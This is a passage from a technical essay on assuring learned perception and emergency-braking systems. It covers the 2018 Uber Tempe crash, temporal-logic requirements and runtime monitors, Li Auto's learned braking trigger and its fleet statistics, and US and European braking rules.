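Later projects have started with easier conditions. In AutomatedTrain, Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and their partners equipped two prototype trains for driverless shunting and parking. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a rail digitalisation programme involved in the project, the trains carry no passengers and travel at no more than 40 km/h. Even with a freight train's weak brakes, the sight distance needed at that speed would be under 180 metres. In September 2026, the partners reported that fully automated operation is technically feasible on regular tracks (Claij, 2026, *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*). This shows that the technology works but does not establish a miss rate. Another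 project, RemODtrAIn, uses learned obstacle detection only to support a person who drives trains remotely in depots (Railways Africa, 2025, *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations*).

### What the rail standards accept

The European rail standards do not yet provide a way to certify a learned obstacle detector. According to Thomas and Conrad, EN 50716, the 2023 software standard, mentions AI but gives no guidance on when developers may use it or how to certify it. EN 50129, which covers electronic signalling systems, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. Two networks can miss the same person without any hardware fault, so the central argument of the freight-train assessment falls outside the standard. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products,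 which allows a safety case to include the remaining errors of machine learning but sets no numerical limit for them.

New documents have filled some of the gaps. In 2025, safe.trAIn produced two specifications, one on terminology and one on describing the operational design domain (VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025)). In July 2025, the German standards body published DIN SPEC 91516, which describes how to measure a train driver's performance by reliability analysis, simulators, field experiments or accident statistics. It does not set the performance values for authorising a driverless train (DIN 2025). For now, developers have to propose such a value and justify it under Regulation 402/2013.

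## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: unstable classification and delayed braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash. At 71 km/h, the car needed only about 28 metres to stop with the strongest braking that Uber's software permitted, 7 m/s². But the software never identified her as a pedestrian, and it did not brake for her.

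The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), names a probable cause and contributing factors that concern people and organisations, but does not assign blame. It also examines the software's limitations.

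### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own lidar, radars, cameras and driving software. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the class to assign the object a likely goal. For example, the goal assigned to a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. The software predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions.

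Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. An object classified as "other" also had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none | Radar detects her and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 s | other | stationary | Lidar detects her, and the software treats her as a new object |
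| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary | History lost |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane | Class unchanged, so history is available |
| 3.8–2.7 s | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary or along the next lane | History lost at each change |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary | History lost |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane | Class unchanged, so history is available |
| 1.5 s | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
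| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | – | – | The operator takes the steering wheel, at 63 km/h |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never predicted that the woman would cross the road, though she was walking across it the whole time and her earlier positions would have been enough to predict her path. She entered the lane next to the car's 3.9 seconds before the impact. That lane is 4.1 metres wide, so at a brisk 1.6 metres per second she would reach the car's lane 2.6 seconds later and be in the middle of it when the car arrived.

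### What the software lacked, and why it waited

Part of the failure was an incomplete specification. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could have extrapolated the victim's path from her measured speed, but only while it consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people cross roads between crosswalks. Its operators met them routinely and trained with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians.

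The design also did not require the software to keep treating an object as the same object when its class changed. A person pushing a bicycle resembles two of the four classes, so some uncertainty about the class was to be expected. This uncertainty became dangerous because each change of class erased the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. Classifying her as "other" made this worse, because the software predicted that objects it could not identify would stay still.

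The timing failure came from a one-second delay that Uber deliberately built into emergency braking because it feared false activations. Uber called this delay action suppression. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. During the delay, the software could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The operator received no warning when the delay began.

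If the hazard remained after one second, the software braked up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

Under these limits, the software detected the emergency too late for the car to stop before hitting the woman. At the permitted rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car travels almost 26 metres in that time. It then needs another 16 metres to stop. To stop short of her, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact, when the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. Because of the missing specification, the car could no longer stop in time when action suppression began.

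Removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference, because the software would still have ruled out hard braking once braking could not prevent the collision. If the software had instead braked as hard as its limits allowed from 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 50 km/h instead of 63. If the braking could also have built up at 20 m/s² per second, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h.

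Uber also removed action suppression and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. The new software keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes and can predict that a pedestrian will cross between crosswalks. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash.

When Uber replayed the sensor data through its new software, the software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is weaker evidence than a test on unfamiliar situations, because the developers already knew what had gone wrong. Uber also reported that false alarms did not increase without action suppression, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

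### The operator, the company and the factory brakes

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system.

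People are poor at watching a system that rarely fails, a problem known as automation complacency. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan.

The NTSB found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address complacency contributed to the crash. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. Another developer has since acquired the Uber unit, and the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation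 as closed in April 2024.

The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it in autonomous mode because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

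The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in a physical test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

In Volvo's simulations, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. Volvo's system could prevent the collision without stopping the car, because slowing it gave the pedestrian time to walk clear. The taxiing aircraft described earlier had a monitor and a trusted fallback. The Uber car had two possible fallbacks, the operator and Volvo's braking system, but the operator was looking at a phone and the braking system was switched off.

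### Writing requirements about time

Developers usually score a detector one image at a time, so labeling the woman a vehicle in one image and "other" in the next counts only as two wrong labels. The score does not reflect how often the class changed, although in Tempe the system discarded her tracking history at each change.

Temporal logic is a notation for requirements about sequences. It adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic, so a formula is true or false for a whole recording instead of a single moment. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the Tempe crash as a reason for extending temporal logic to perception. In the paper's Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), a formula can refer to every object in an image, including its class, confidence and bounding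 box. It can also store the time at which an object had some property and compare the object with later images.

One of their requirements is that the system assign a class to every new object within a second and keep that class until the object disappears. They checked this on six consecutive street images, covering 0.2 seconds, from the public KITTI dataset. The detector violated the requirement in the third image, where it changed a cyclist's class to pedestrian.

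That requirement may be too strict, since a detector should be allowed to correct a mistake. A looser version is: "A tracked object may not change class more than once in a second unless the planner treats it as a hazard." In slightly simplified notation, this becomes

□ ∀i. x. [ change(i) → □ ( (0 < τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ change(i)) → hazard(i) ) ]

∀i means "for every object i", → means "implies" and ∧ means "and". The variable x stores the time of the current image, and τ is the time of whichever later image the program is checking. change(i) is true if the object's class differs from its class in the previous image, and hazard(i) is true if the planner is treating the object as a hazard. STPL has no built-in function for hazard(i), but its software lets users add their own.

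If an object's classification changes twice within one second, the formula requires the planner to be treating the object as a hazard at the later change. The table applies the formula to an invented sequence with one object and an image every 0.4 seconds.

| Time | Class | Time since the previous change | Treated as a hazard? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | vehicle | – | no | met |
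| 0.4 s | other | first change | no | met |
| 0.8 s | vehicle | 0.4 s | no | violated |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | 0.4 s | yes | met |
| 1.6 s | bicycle | no change | yes | met |
| 2.0 s | bicycle | no change | no | met |
| 2.4 s | other | 1.2 s | no | met |

The change at 1.2 seconds is allowed because the planner is already treating the object as a hazard. The change at 2.4 seconds is allowed because more than a second has passed since the last one. The formula as a whole is still false because "always" allows no exceptions.

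### Whether the formula would have exposed the fault

In Tempe, the classification changed 4.2 seconds before impact and then several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. The system would therefore have violated the requirement no later than 2.7 seconds before impact, half a second before the car had to start braking.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that a tracker gives each object a permanent number, but Uber's software treated the woman as a new object each time it changed her class. If it also gave her a new number each time, each numbered object would have kept a single class for as long as it was tracked, and the formula would have been true throughout.

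They suggest replacing the numbers assigned to objects with a check for overlapping bounding boxes. Their version also requires the classes to match, so an engineer would have to drop that condition to detect class changes. The check could still confuse two objects in the same place. In the first KITTI image, the detector reports a cyclist and a pedestrian whose boxes overlap, and a person pushing a bicycle could produce the same result. The numbers can also be wrong. In the fifth KITTI image, object 2 appears to be the pedestrian numbered 3 in the previous image.

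Such formulas could still have helped before the crash. The STPL software checks recordings, and it can check this requirement without correct labels. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so engineers could have searched the recordings for objects that kept changing class. Someone would first have had to think of the requirement, and the notation does not help with that. Uber already knew that people crossed between crosswalks and could have written that requirement in plain English.

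Formal notation does make it harder to leave conflicts between requirements unresolved. Suppose Uber's engineers had written that the car must brake within 100 milliseconds of detecting a hazard, an example from Yang and Wang's paper, discussed below. Action suppression would have violated this requirement every time. The engineers would have had to drop one of the two or state exactly when a delay was acceptable.

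### Turning a formula into a monitor

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, use temporal formulas while the car is driving. Their framework, FAME, translates a formula into a small program that checks the detector's output and can trigger a fallback. For requirements of the form "at least 90% of recent images", the program stores the latest results and counts how many meet the condition. In their test with a YOLOv4 detector, the program used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector and less than a megabyte of memory.

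They tested one requirement in a driving simulator. While a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the detector must report that person with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 scenarios with heavy rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures.

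Yang and Wang use "critical safety violations" to describe these violations of the requirement, which were not collisions. In one, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images before recovering. In another, the car turned towards a low sun and the detector failed to detect a nearby pedestrian in 12 consecutive images. The monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

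The detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because Yang and Wang counted failures using the same requirement that the monitor checks. With only 31 failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 scenarios, but its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6% per scenario, which would be far too high for a car that meets such situations every day.

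The thresholds also depend on the detector. In the six KITTI images, the detector's confidence is never above 0.8 for any pedestrian, so a monitor with this threshold would raise an alarm for every pedestrian within 30 metres. Waiting for several bad images uses up time that the car may need for braking.

### A consistent answer can still be wrong

In the two failures that FAME missed, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor checks only objects that the detector reports as pedestrians, so it had nothing to check. Yang and Wang propose adding a requirement that the detector never classify a pedestrian as a statue. Developers can check this in a simulator, where they know which objects are pedestrians. A monitor in a real car would have to identify the pedestrians itself, which is the task that the developers could not specify.

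The Tempe recording includes a similar case. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software consistently classified the woman as a bicycle, and for most of that time it could use her earlier positions. It still predicted that she would continue along the next lane. A formula requiring a stable class would have been true during that time, which included the last moment when the car could have stopped within its braking limits.

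Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that the written contract for a perception component cover response time and consistency over time, and that the component report explicitly when it does not know what it has detected. Uber's software had a label for this, "other", but the planner treated objects with that label as stationary. A contract therefore also has to state what the planner must do with an unknown object.

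One option is to require the car to slow down whenever an object's measured movement will take it into the car's path within three seconds, whatever the object's class. A program can check this using positions and speeds, much as the taxiing monitor checks the distance to the runway edge. The requirement would have covered the woman in Tempe whether the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". But the car would also slow down for people who stop at the kerb, so its developers would still have to decide how many false activations to accept.

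## A learned braking trigger in production cars: evidence from a billion kilometres

In a conventional emergency braking system, a hand-written rule determines when the car brakes, for example when the time to collision (TTC) falls below a limit. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (June 2026), Wang, Zhan and colleagues at the car maker Li Auto describe a system in which a neural network makes this decision. They report that hundreds of thousands of cars drove more than a billion kilometres with it in six months, and they believe it is the first learned braking trigger in mass production.

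Other software first detects and tracks the objects around the car, so the network does not have to recognise pedestrians. Its specification is ill-defined because people who agree on the situation can still disagree about whether the car should brake, as in the earlier example of an adult standing at the kerb.

### From tracked motion to a brake command

The network runs at 20 frames a second. It receives the position, speed, acceleration and orientation of the car and of every tracked object over the last 60 frames, or 3 seconds. It first summarises each object's movement over time, then relates the objects to one another and outputs the probability that braking is warranted. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the car brakes.

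A timer starts the calculation every 50 milliseconds, but Wang and colleagues do not give a worst-case execution time.

The network's listed inputs do not include an object's class, so a change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" would not directly affect the braking decision, whereas in Tempe it erased the pedestrian's history. The network still loses an object's history if the tracker loses the object, and it receives no data about an object that the detector misses.

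### Labels near the moment of braking

The human-labelled data come from 10,000 recorded events, which the engineers cut into about a million overlapping windows of 60 frames. Annotators marked a fifth of these windows as requiring braking. According to Wang and colleagues, annotators tolerate different amounts of risk, so their labels are least reliable near the moment braking becomes necessary. Suppose a cyclist drifts into the car's lane. If one annotator would brake 1.8 seconds before the collision and another 1.4 seconds before, they give opposite labels to eight windows, since there are 20 windows a second.

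Bensalem and colleagues call the resulting error the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a task. If 60 out of 100 annotators would brake in a given window, even the best network's output conflicts with the other 40 labels. Clearer labelling rules can reduce this error, but training cannot.

Li Auto's engineers instead trained a trial network on all the labels and looked for windows near the marked moment where its output still differed from the annotators' labels. They found about 70,000, an average of seven per event. If the windows are 50 milliseconds apart, seven of them span 0.35 seconds, about as long as the whole time budget in the earlier emergency braking example. The engineers dropped the labels for these windows but kept the recordings as unlabelled data.

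The trial network's errors measure disagreement between people only indirectly, because the network may also have been wrong about hazards that are rare but clear, such as a child running out between parked cars. In any such case, the engineers discarded a correct label. They could have estimated how often this happened by asking several people to label a sample of the 70,000 windows.

### A teacher, a student and a rule

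Labelling is expensive, but the cars on the road supply unlabelled recordings at almost no cost. Li Auto used up to a billion windows of them, with one network as a teacher and another as a student. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The teacher estimates, for each unlabelled window, the probability that braking is warranted.
2. A simple rule rejects the estimate if the teacher is more than 90% sure that the car should brake although the TTC is above 10 seconds.
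3. The student learns from the remaining estimates and from the human labels.
4. The engineers' program tests how one learning step on the teacher's estimates would change the student's performance on the human-labelled windows, and adjusts the teacher to improve it. It also penalises the teacher for contradicting the TTC rule.

The rule is a partial specification, like the eight-foot height limit for pedestrians. Nobody can define exactly when a car should brake, but a car with more than ten seconds to spare should not. Because the rule only identifies when braking is wrong, it cannot correct a teacher that misses a hazard.

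It is needed because a fifth of the labelled windows require braking, while hardly any ordinary driving does. A teacher trained mainly on dangerous events tends to classify harmless scenes as dangerous. The student learns these errors, and the feedback in the fourth step can reinforce them.

Wang and colleagues also derive a bound on the student's errors. If every wrong decision counts equally, it becomes

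error rate ≤ s + Γ + (1 − q)

Here s is the share of decisions in which the student contradicts an accepted estimate, Γ is the share in which the rule accepts a wrong estimate from the teacher, and q is the share of estimates that the rule accepts. The bound shows why the engineers wanted to remove wrong estimates without rejecting many good ones, but it is far too weak for a safety case. In their experiments q was 99.2%, so the bound cannot fall below 0.8%. At 20 decisions a second, that would allow a wrong decision about every six seconds. Nobody can measure Γ exactly either, because that would require the correct answer for every window.

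### Simulated accidents and harmless scenes

The engineers tested the method on 2,000 recorded accidents and 6,000 harmless scenes that might provoke unnecessary braking. The simulated car follows the recording until the network triggers, then brakes. It scores 100 safety points if it avoids the accident. If it still crashes, its score is the percentage of its speed that it lost before impact. For example, a car that triggers at 20 m/s and hits something at 5 m/s scores 75 points. In the harmless scenes, the car loses comfort points in the same proportion for unnecessary braking.

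| System | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Li Auto's rule-based system | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| Network trained on human labels only | 47.9 | 92.7 |
| Teacher and student, without the safeguards | 62.4 | 81.7 |
| Full method | 67.8 | 97.7 |

Training on the human labels alone produced a network that was no safer than the rules and less comfortable. Adding the unlabelled data raised the safety score but at first also caused much more unnecessary braking. Removing the 70,000 doubtful labels from the teacher's guidance alone raised the comfort score from 81.7 to 95.9. Using the TTC rule and its penalty instead raised it to 97.2.

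The network's safety score of 67.8 could mean that it avoided fewer than 68% of the accidents and reduced the impact speed in the rest. Its comfort score of 97.7 is just as ambiguous, but is equivalent to a needless full stop in 140 of the 6,000 scenes, compared with 226 for the rules.

The improvement on both scores is good evidence for the training method, because adjusting a threshold usually improves one score and worsens the other. It is weaker evidence for the cars on the road, because the scores come from a network trained on 100 million unlabelled windows and the cars use one trained on a billion. Wang and colleagues report that the safety score kept rising with more data and that comfort stayed stable. The simulation also keeps other road users on their recorded paths whatever the car does, so it cannot show how a lorry behind would react to sudden braking.

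### Ten million kilometres without braking

For the first 10 million kilometres on the road, the network ran in shadow mode, in which the car recorded the network's braking triggers without acting on them. Experts reviewed every trigger and found more than 100 valid ones for each false one.

This ratio does not give the rate of false braking, because Wang and colleagues do not publish the number of triggers. The ratio would be 110 to 1 if 9 of 1,000 triggers were false, which is one every 1.1 million kilometres, or if 90 of 10,000 were false, which is one every 110,000 kilometres.

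Reviewing triggers also provides no information about missed hazards. Suppose 1,000 dangerous situations arise. A network that triggers in 900 of them and raises 9 false alarms has 100 correct triggers for every false alarm. A network that triggers in only 100 of them and raises one false alarm has the same ratio, but it misses 900 hazards. To look for missed hazards, reviewers would also have to examine moments when the network did not trigger but the driver braked hard or the car hit something.

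Deciding whether a trigger was valid requires a judgement about risk. The reviewers double-checked each case, which removes careless mistakes. But if they all follow the same company guidelines, they may agree and still accept more braking than drivers would.

### A billion kilometres with the brakes connected

Li Auto then let the network brake. Over more than a billion kilometres, the cars drove 35% further per accident than with the rules alone, which means 26% fewer accidents per kilometre. The company counted accidents using impact sensors and reports from drivers. It published only the relative change, citing a compliance review.

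This is the most relevant evidence in the paper, because it measures harm instead of agreement with a label. It also includes some of the harm from false braking, such as when another vehicle hits the braking car from behind. Chance is probably not the main concern, because a fleet that drives a billion kilometres has many minor accidents. If there had been 135 accidents under the rules and 100 with the network over the same distance, the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere between 4% and 75%. With a hundred times as many accidents, the range would be 31% to 39%.

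More seriously, the two groups may have differed in other ways. Wang and colleagues do not explain which cars, roads and months make up the baseline. If the baseline came from winter and the new figures from summer, the accident rate might have fallen anyway. Newer cars may have better sensors, and the same software update may also have improved the tracking.

The size of the effect is a reason to ask for these details. Emergency braking cannot prevent some accidents, such as another driver hitting the car while it is parked. If braking could influence 40% of all accidents that happened under the rules, the network would have had to prevent about 65% of that 40%. This is possible, but the effect would be easier to explain if it had a second cause.

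Li Auto installs the software over the air, so it could settle the matter by assigning the network at random to half of a group of similar cars, keeping only the rules in the other half, and comparing accidents over the same months. The term "rule-only baseline" suggests that the rules stay active alongside the network, but Wang and colleagues do not describe how the two work together. If the network can only add braking, the car will still brake whenever the rules alone would have.

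### What distance can prove

For rare events such as fatal crashes, even a billion kilometres is not much. Suppose such crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After a billion kilometres without a fatal crash, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 3 per billion.

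In 2016, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used this calculation to estimate how far autonomous cars would have to drive to prove their safety. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 6.8 per billion kilometres. To show a lower rate, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Li Auto's customers do so in less than three months, so distance is no longer the obstacle it was in 2016.

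However, a fleet of this size will probably have fatal crashes, and each one raises the bound:

| Fatal crashes in a billion km | 95% upper bound per billion km |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 10.5 |

With three or more, the fleet's record could no longer show that its rate is below the 2013 American average, which is an easy standard for new cars to meet. A comparison with the old braking system would need far more data. If the network reduced fatal crashes by 26%, the same as for accidents in general, each system would have to drive about 15 billion kilometres for an even chance of a statistically significant result. Li Auto's fleet would need more than seven years to drive that distance with just one of the systems.

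These figures also describe the driver and the brake together. The driver handles nearly all of the billion kilometres, and the network matters only in the few dangerous moments when the driver does not react in time. The same distance in a car without a driver would be a much harder test.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Li Auto retrains its network on new recordings, and a retrained network can behave differently in situations that the old one handled well. If the company released three versions in six months, the latest would have only a third of the distance. Even with no fatal crashes, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would then be 9 per billion kilometres instead of 3. Developers could count the earlier distance too, but they would need separate evidence that the update has not made the car less safe.

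Differences in driving conditions weaken the count as evidence in the same way. Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error rate in terms of an operational profile, which gives the probability of meeting each possible input. If 2% of the distance was on snow, the fleet has driven only 20 million kilometres on snow, and the bound for snow is 150 per billion kilometres. A company that starts selling its cars in a snowier country changes the profile, so its earlier average no longer applies.

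### A written rule around a large driving model

Engineers can also leave the driving to a learned model and write the emergency brake as an explicit rule. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) describe such a system in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*. They entered it in a simulated driving competition in November 2026. A vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters plans the car's path. Without the brake, the car hit something in front of it in 26% of runs, and in 64% of these collisions the model's last plan did not include slowing down.

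The brake uses a separate detector, which looks for people and vehicles in the front camera's image. A program estimates where each object touches the ground and keeps those close to the planned path. For the nearest one, it calculates the distance d and the closing speed c, and from these a braking margin g and the deceleration a that the car needs:

g = d − 2.5 m − 0.4 s · c  and  a = c² / 2g

The car brakes if the required deceleration, a, exceeds 3 m/s² or the margin is used up. For example, a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s needs to decelerate at 2.7 m/s² when it is 50 metres away, so it does not brake yet. At 45 metres it needs 3.1 m/s², so it brakes. The check runs on every image, ten times a second, whereas the large model computes a plan only twice a second and takes about 250 milliseconds each time.

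Hiratsuka and colleagues chose the settings by replaying recorded runs. Their first version reacted at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but it also braked in 29 of the 46 runs that had no incident. Cars parked at the kerb caused most of these false activations. The image box around a parked car seen at an angle is wider than the space between the car's wheels, so the box's lower corners appeared to stick out into the planned path.

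They therefore used only the middle 40% of the box's lower edge and narrowed the monitored area from 1.6 to 1.3 metres on each side of the path. They also raised the braking threshold from 2 to 3 m/s². The table shows some of the settings they compared on the same 41 collisions and a new set of 62 runs without incidents.

| Part of lower edge used | Width on each side | Threshold | Collisions caught at least 1 s ahead | Clean runs with false braking |
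|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.6 m | 3 m/s² | 36 of 41 | 38 of 62 |
| middle 70% | 1.45 m | 3 m/s² | 34 of 41 | 24 of 62 |
| middle 40% (chosen) | 1.3 m | 3 m/s² | 29 of 41 | 19 of 62 |
| middle 40% | 1.3 m | 4 m/s² | 29 of 41 | 17 of 62 |

Even the chosen setting braked falsely in almost a third of clean runs, which would be intolerable in a production car. In the simulator, the car was at fault in a collision in 34 of the 150 scenes without the brake and 11 with it, averaged over two rounds. The team had tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

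In the first round, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. The engineers had tuned the brake to the competition's scoring, which served as the specification. The scoring does not treat these collisions as the car's fault, so it rewarded cautious braking. Hiratsuka and colleagues acknowledge that such collisions would be a serious hazard on a real road.

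The written rule has the advantage that engineers can trace its errors to particular settings. Of the 12 collisions that remained in the first round, 6 involved obstacles about 2 metres to one side, which the narrower area excluded until it was too late. Li Auto's engineers cannot trace a missed hazard to a particular number in their network. But their method improved both safety and comfort, while most of the changes in the table improve one but worsen the other. The written rule still depends on a learned detector and on the path chosen by the large model.

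### Braking for anything in the car's path

An emergency brake can work without the detector and without identifying objects. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) built one with its own lidar for speeds up to 30 km/h, described in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*. A program calculates the corridor that the car's body will sweep along its planned path and ignores everything outside it. The corridor's exact shape matters in bends. In simulated tests with an obstacle at the corridor's edge, a program that used a simpler four-sided area detected every obstacle, but so late that the car still hit it in 36% of cases. The car avoided every obstacle when the program used the exact corridor.

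The program then brakes if an object blocks the corridor within stopping distance, or if the car will soon be unable to stop in time. The hazard usually has to persist for two or three lidar scans first, a delay of a few tenths of a second that serves the same purpose as Uber's one-second action suppression.

When a vehicle ahead braked, the program missed 75 of about 140,000 avoidable collisions. When a small object such as a pedestrian crossed the corridor, it missed 24.2% of 34,663 avoidable collisions and braked falsely in 1.12% of harmless crossings. At that rate, a car that meets ten close crossings a day would make a needless emergency stop about every nine days.

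A person who will be hit and one who will just clear the corridor move in much the same way until shortly before the impact, so the program must risk braking either late or unnecessarily. It waits for stronger evidence, which often comes too late. When it did brake for a crossing object, it did so on average 0.35 seconds before the collision would have happened. Pan and colleagues accept the missed cases because they intend the brake as a last resort and expect the main driving system to deal with most crossings earlier.

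### What regulators test

Regulators could make this choice for the manufacturers, but the US federal standard, FMVSS 127, does so only for a few staged situations. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers already fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) that they sell in the US, under a voluntary agreement. FMVSS 127 adds requirements for how well the braking must work.

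eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the government's online text of the rule, describes the tests. A car must avoid touching a pedestrian dummy that crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it. The car's speed can be up to 50, 55, 60 or 65 km/h, depending on the test. Some tests take place in darkness, and in one a child dummy emerges from behind two parked cars. The car must also avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 80 km/h without the driver's help.

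Only two tests cover false activation. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart in the other. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more in either test.

The rule requires braking when a collision is "imminent" but does not define the word, though the tests partly show what it means in practice. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h and a dummy is crossing at 5 km/h towards the middle of the car's front. If the car decelerates at 8 m/s², it has to start braking about a second before the impact to stop in time. The dummy is then still 1.4 metres from the middle of the car's path, which is half a metre outside the path of a car 1.8 metres wide. The car must therefore brake for someone who has not yet stepped in front of it. Like the pedestrians in SMIRK's simulator, the dummy never stops at the last moment, so the tests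 don't cover how the car responds to a person who does.

The tests also take place in favourable conditions, on a dry, straight road with no rain, fog or low sun ahead. The rule sets no limit on how often a car may brake falsely in ordinary traffic, so a system could pass both false-activation tests and still brake for shadows every week.

It also contains no tests with cyclists, which a cycling organisation criticised when the regulator first proposed the rule (Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough Advocates Warn* (2023) quotes the organisation's policy director). A European law made emergency braking standard in 2022. The European tests, set out in UN Regulation 152, also use dummies on a test track, now including dummy cyclists.

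The American tests are due to become binding in September 2029. In spring 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reported that a court challenge to the rule was on hold. On 24 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a delay until September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposed delay to the trouble that cars from the 2025 model year had avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that a road-safety group called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The agency is also asking manufacturers and the public for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking.

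## Waymo's robotaxi in 2025 and 2026: correcting behaviour after deployment

Li Auto's cars have a driver who can stop for a school bus or steer away from a closed lane. Alphabet's Waymo robotaxis have no driver, so the software must do both. In 2025 and 2026, it repeatedly failed to stop for school buses and to stay out of closed lanes. Waymo responded each time by changing the software or restricting where the cars could drive, but both kinds of violation continued.

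### Passing stopped school buses

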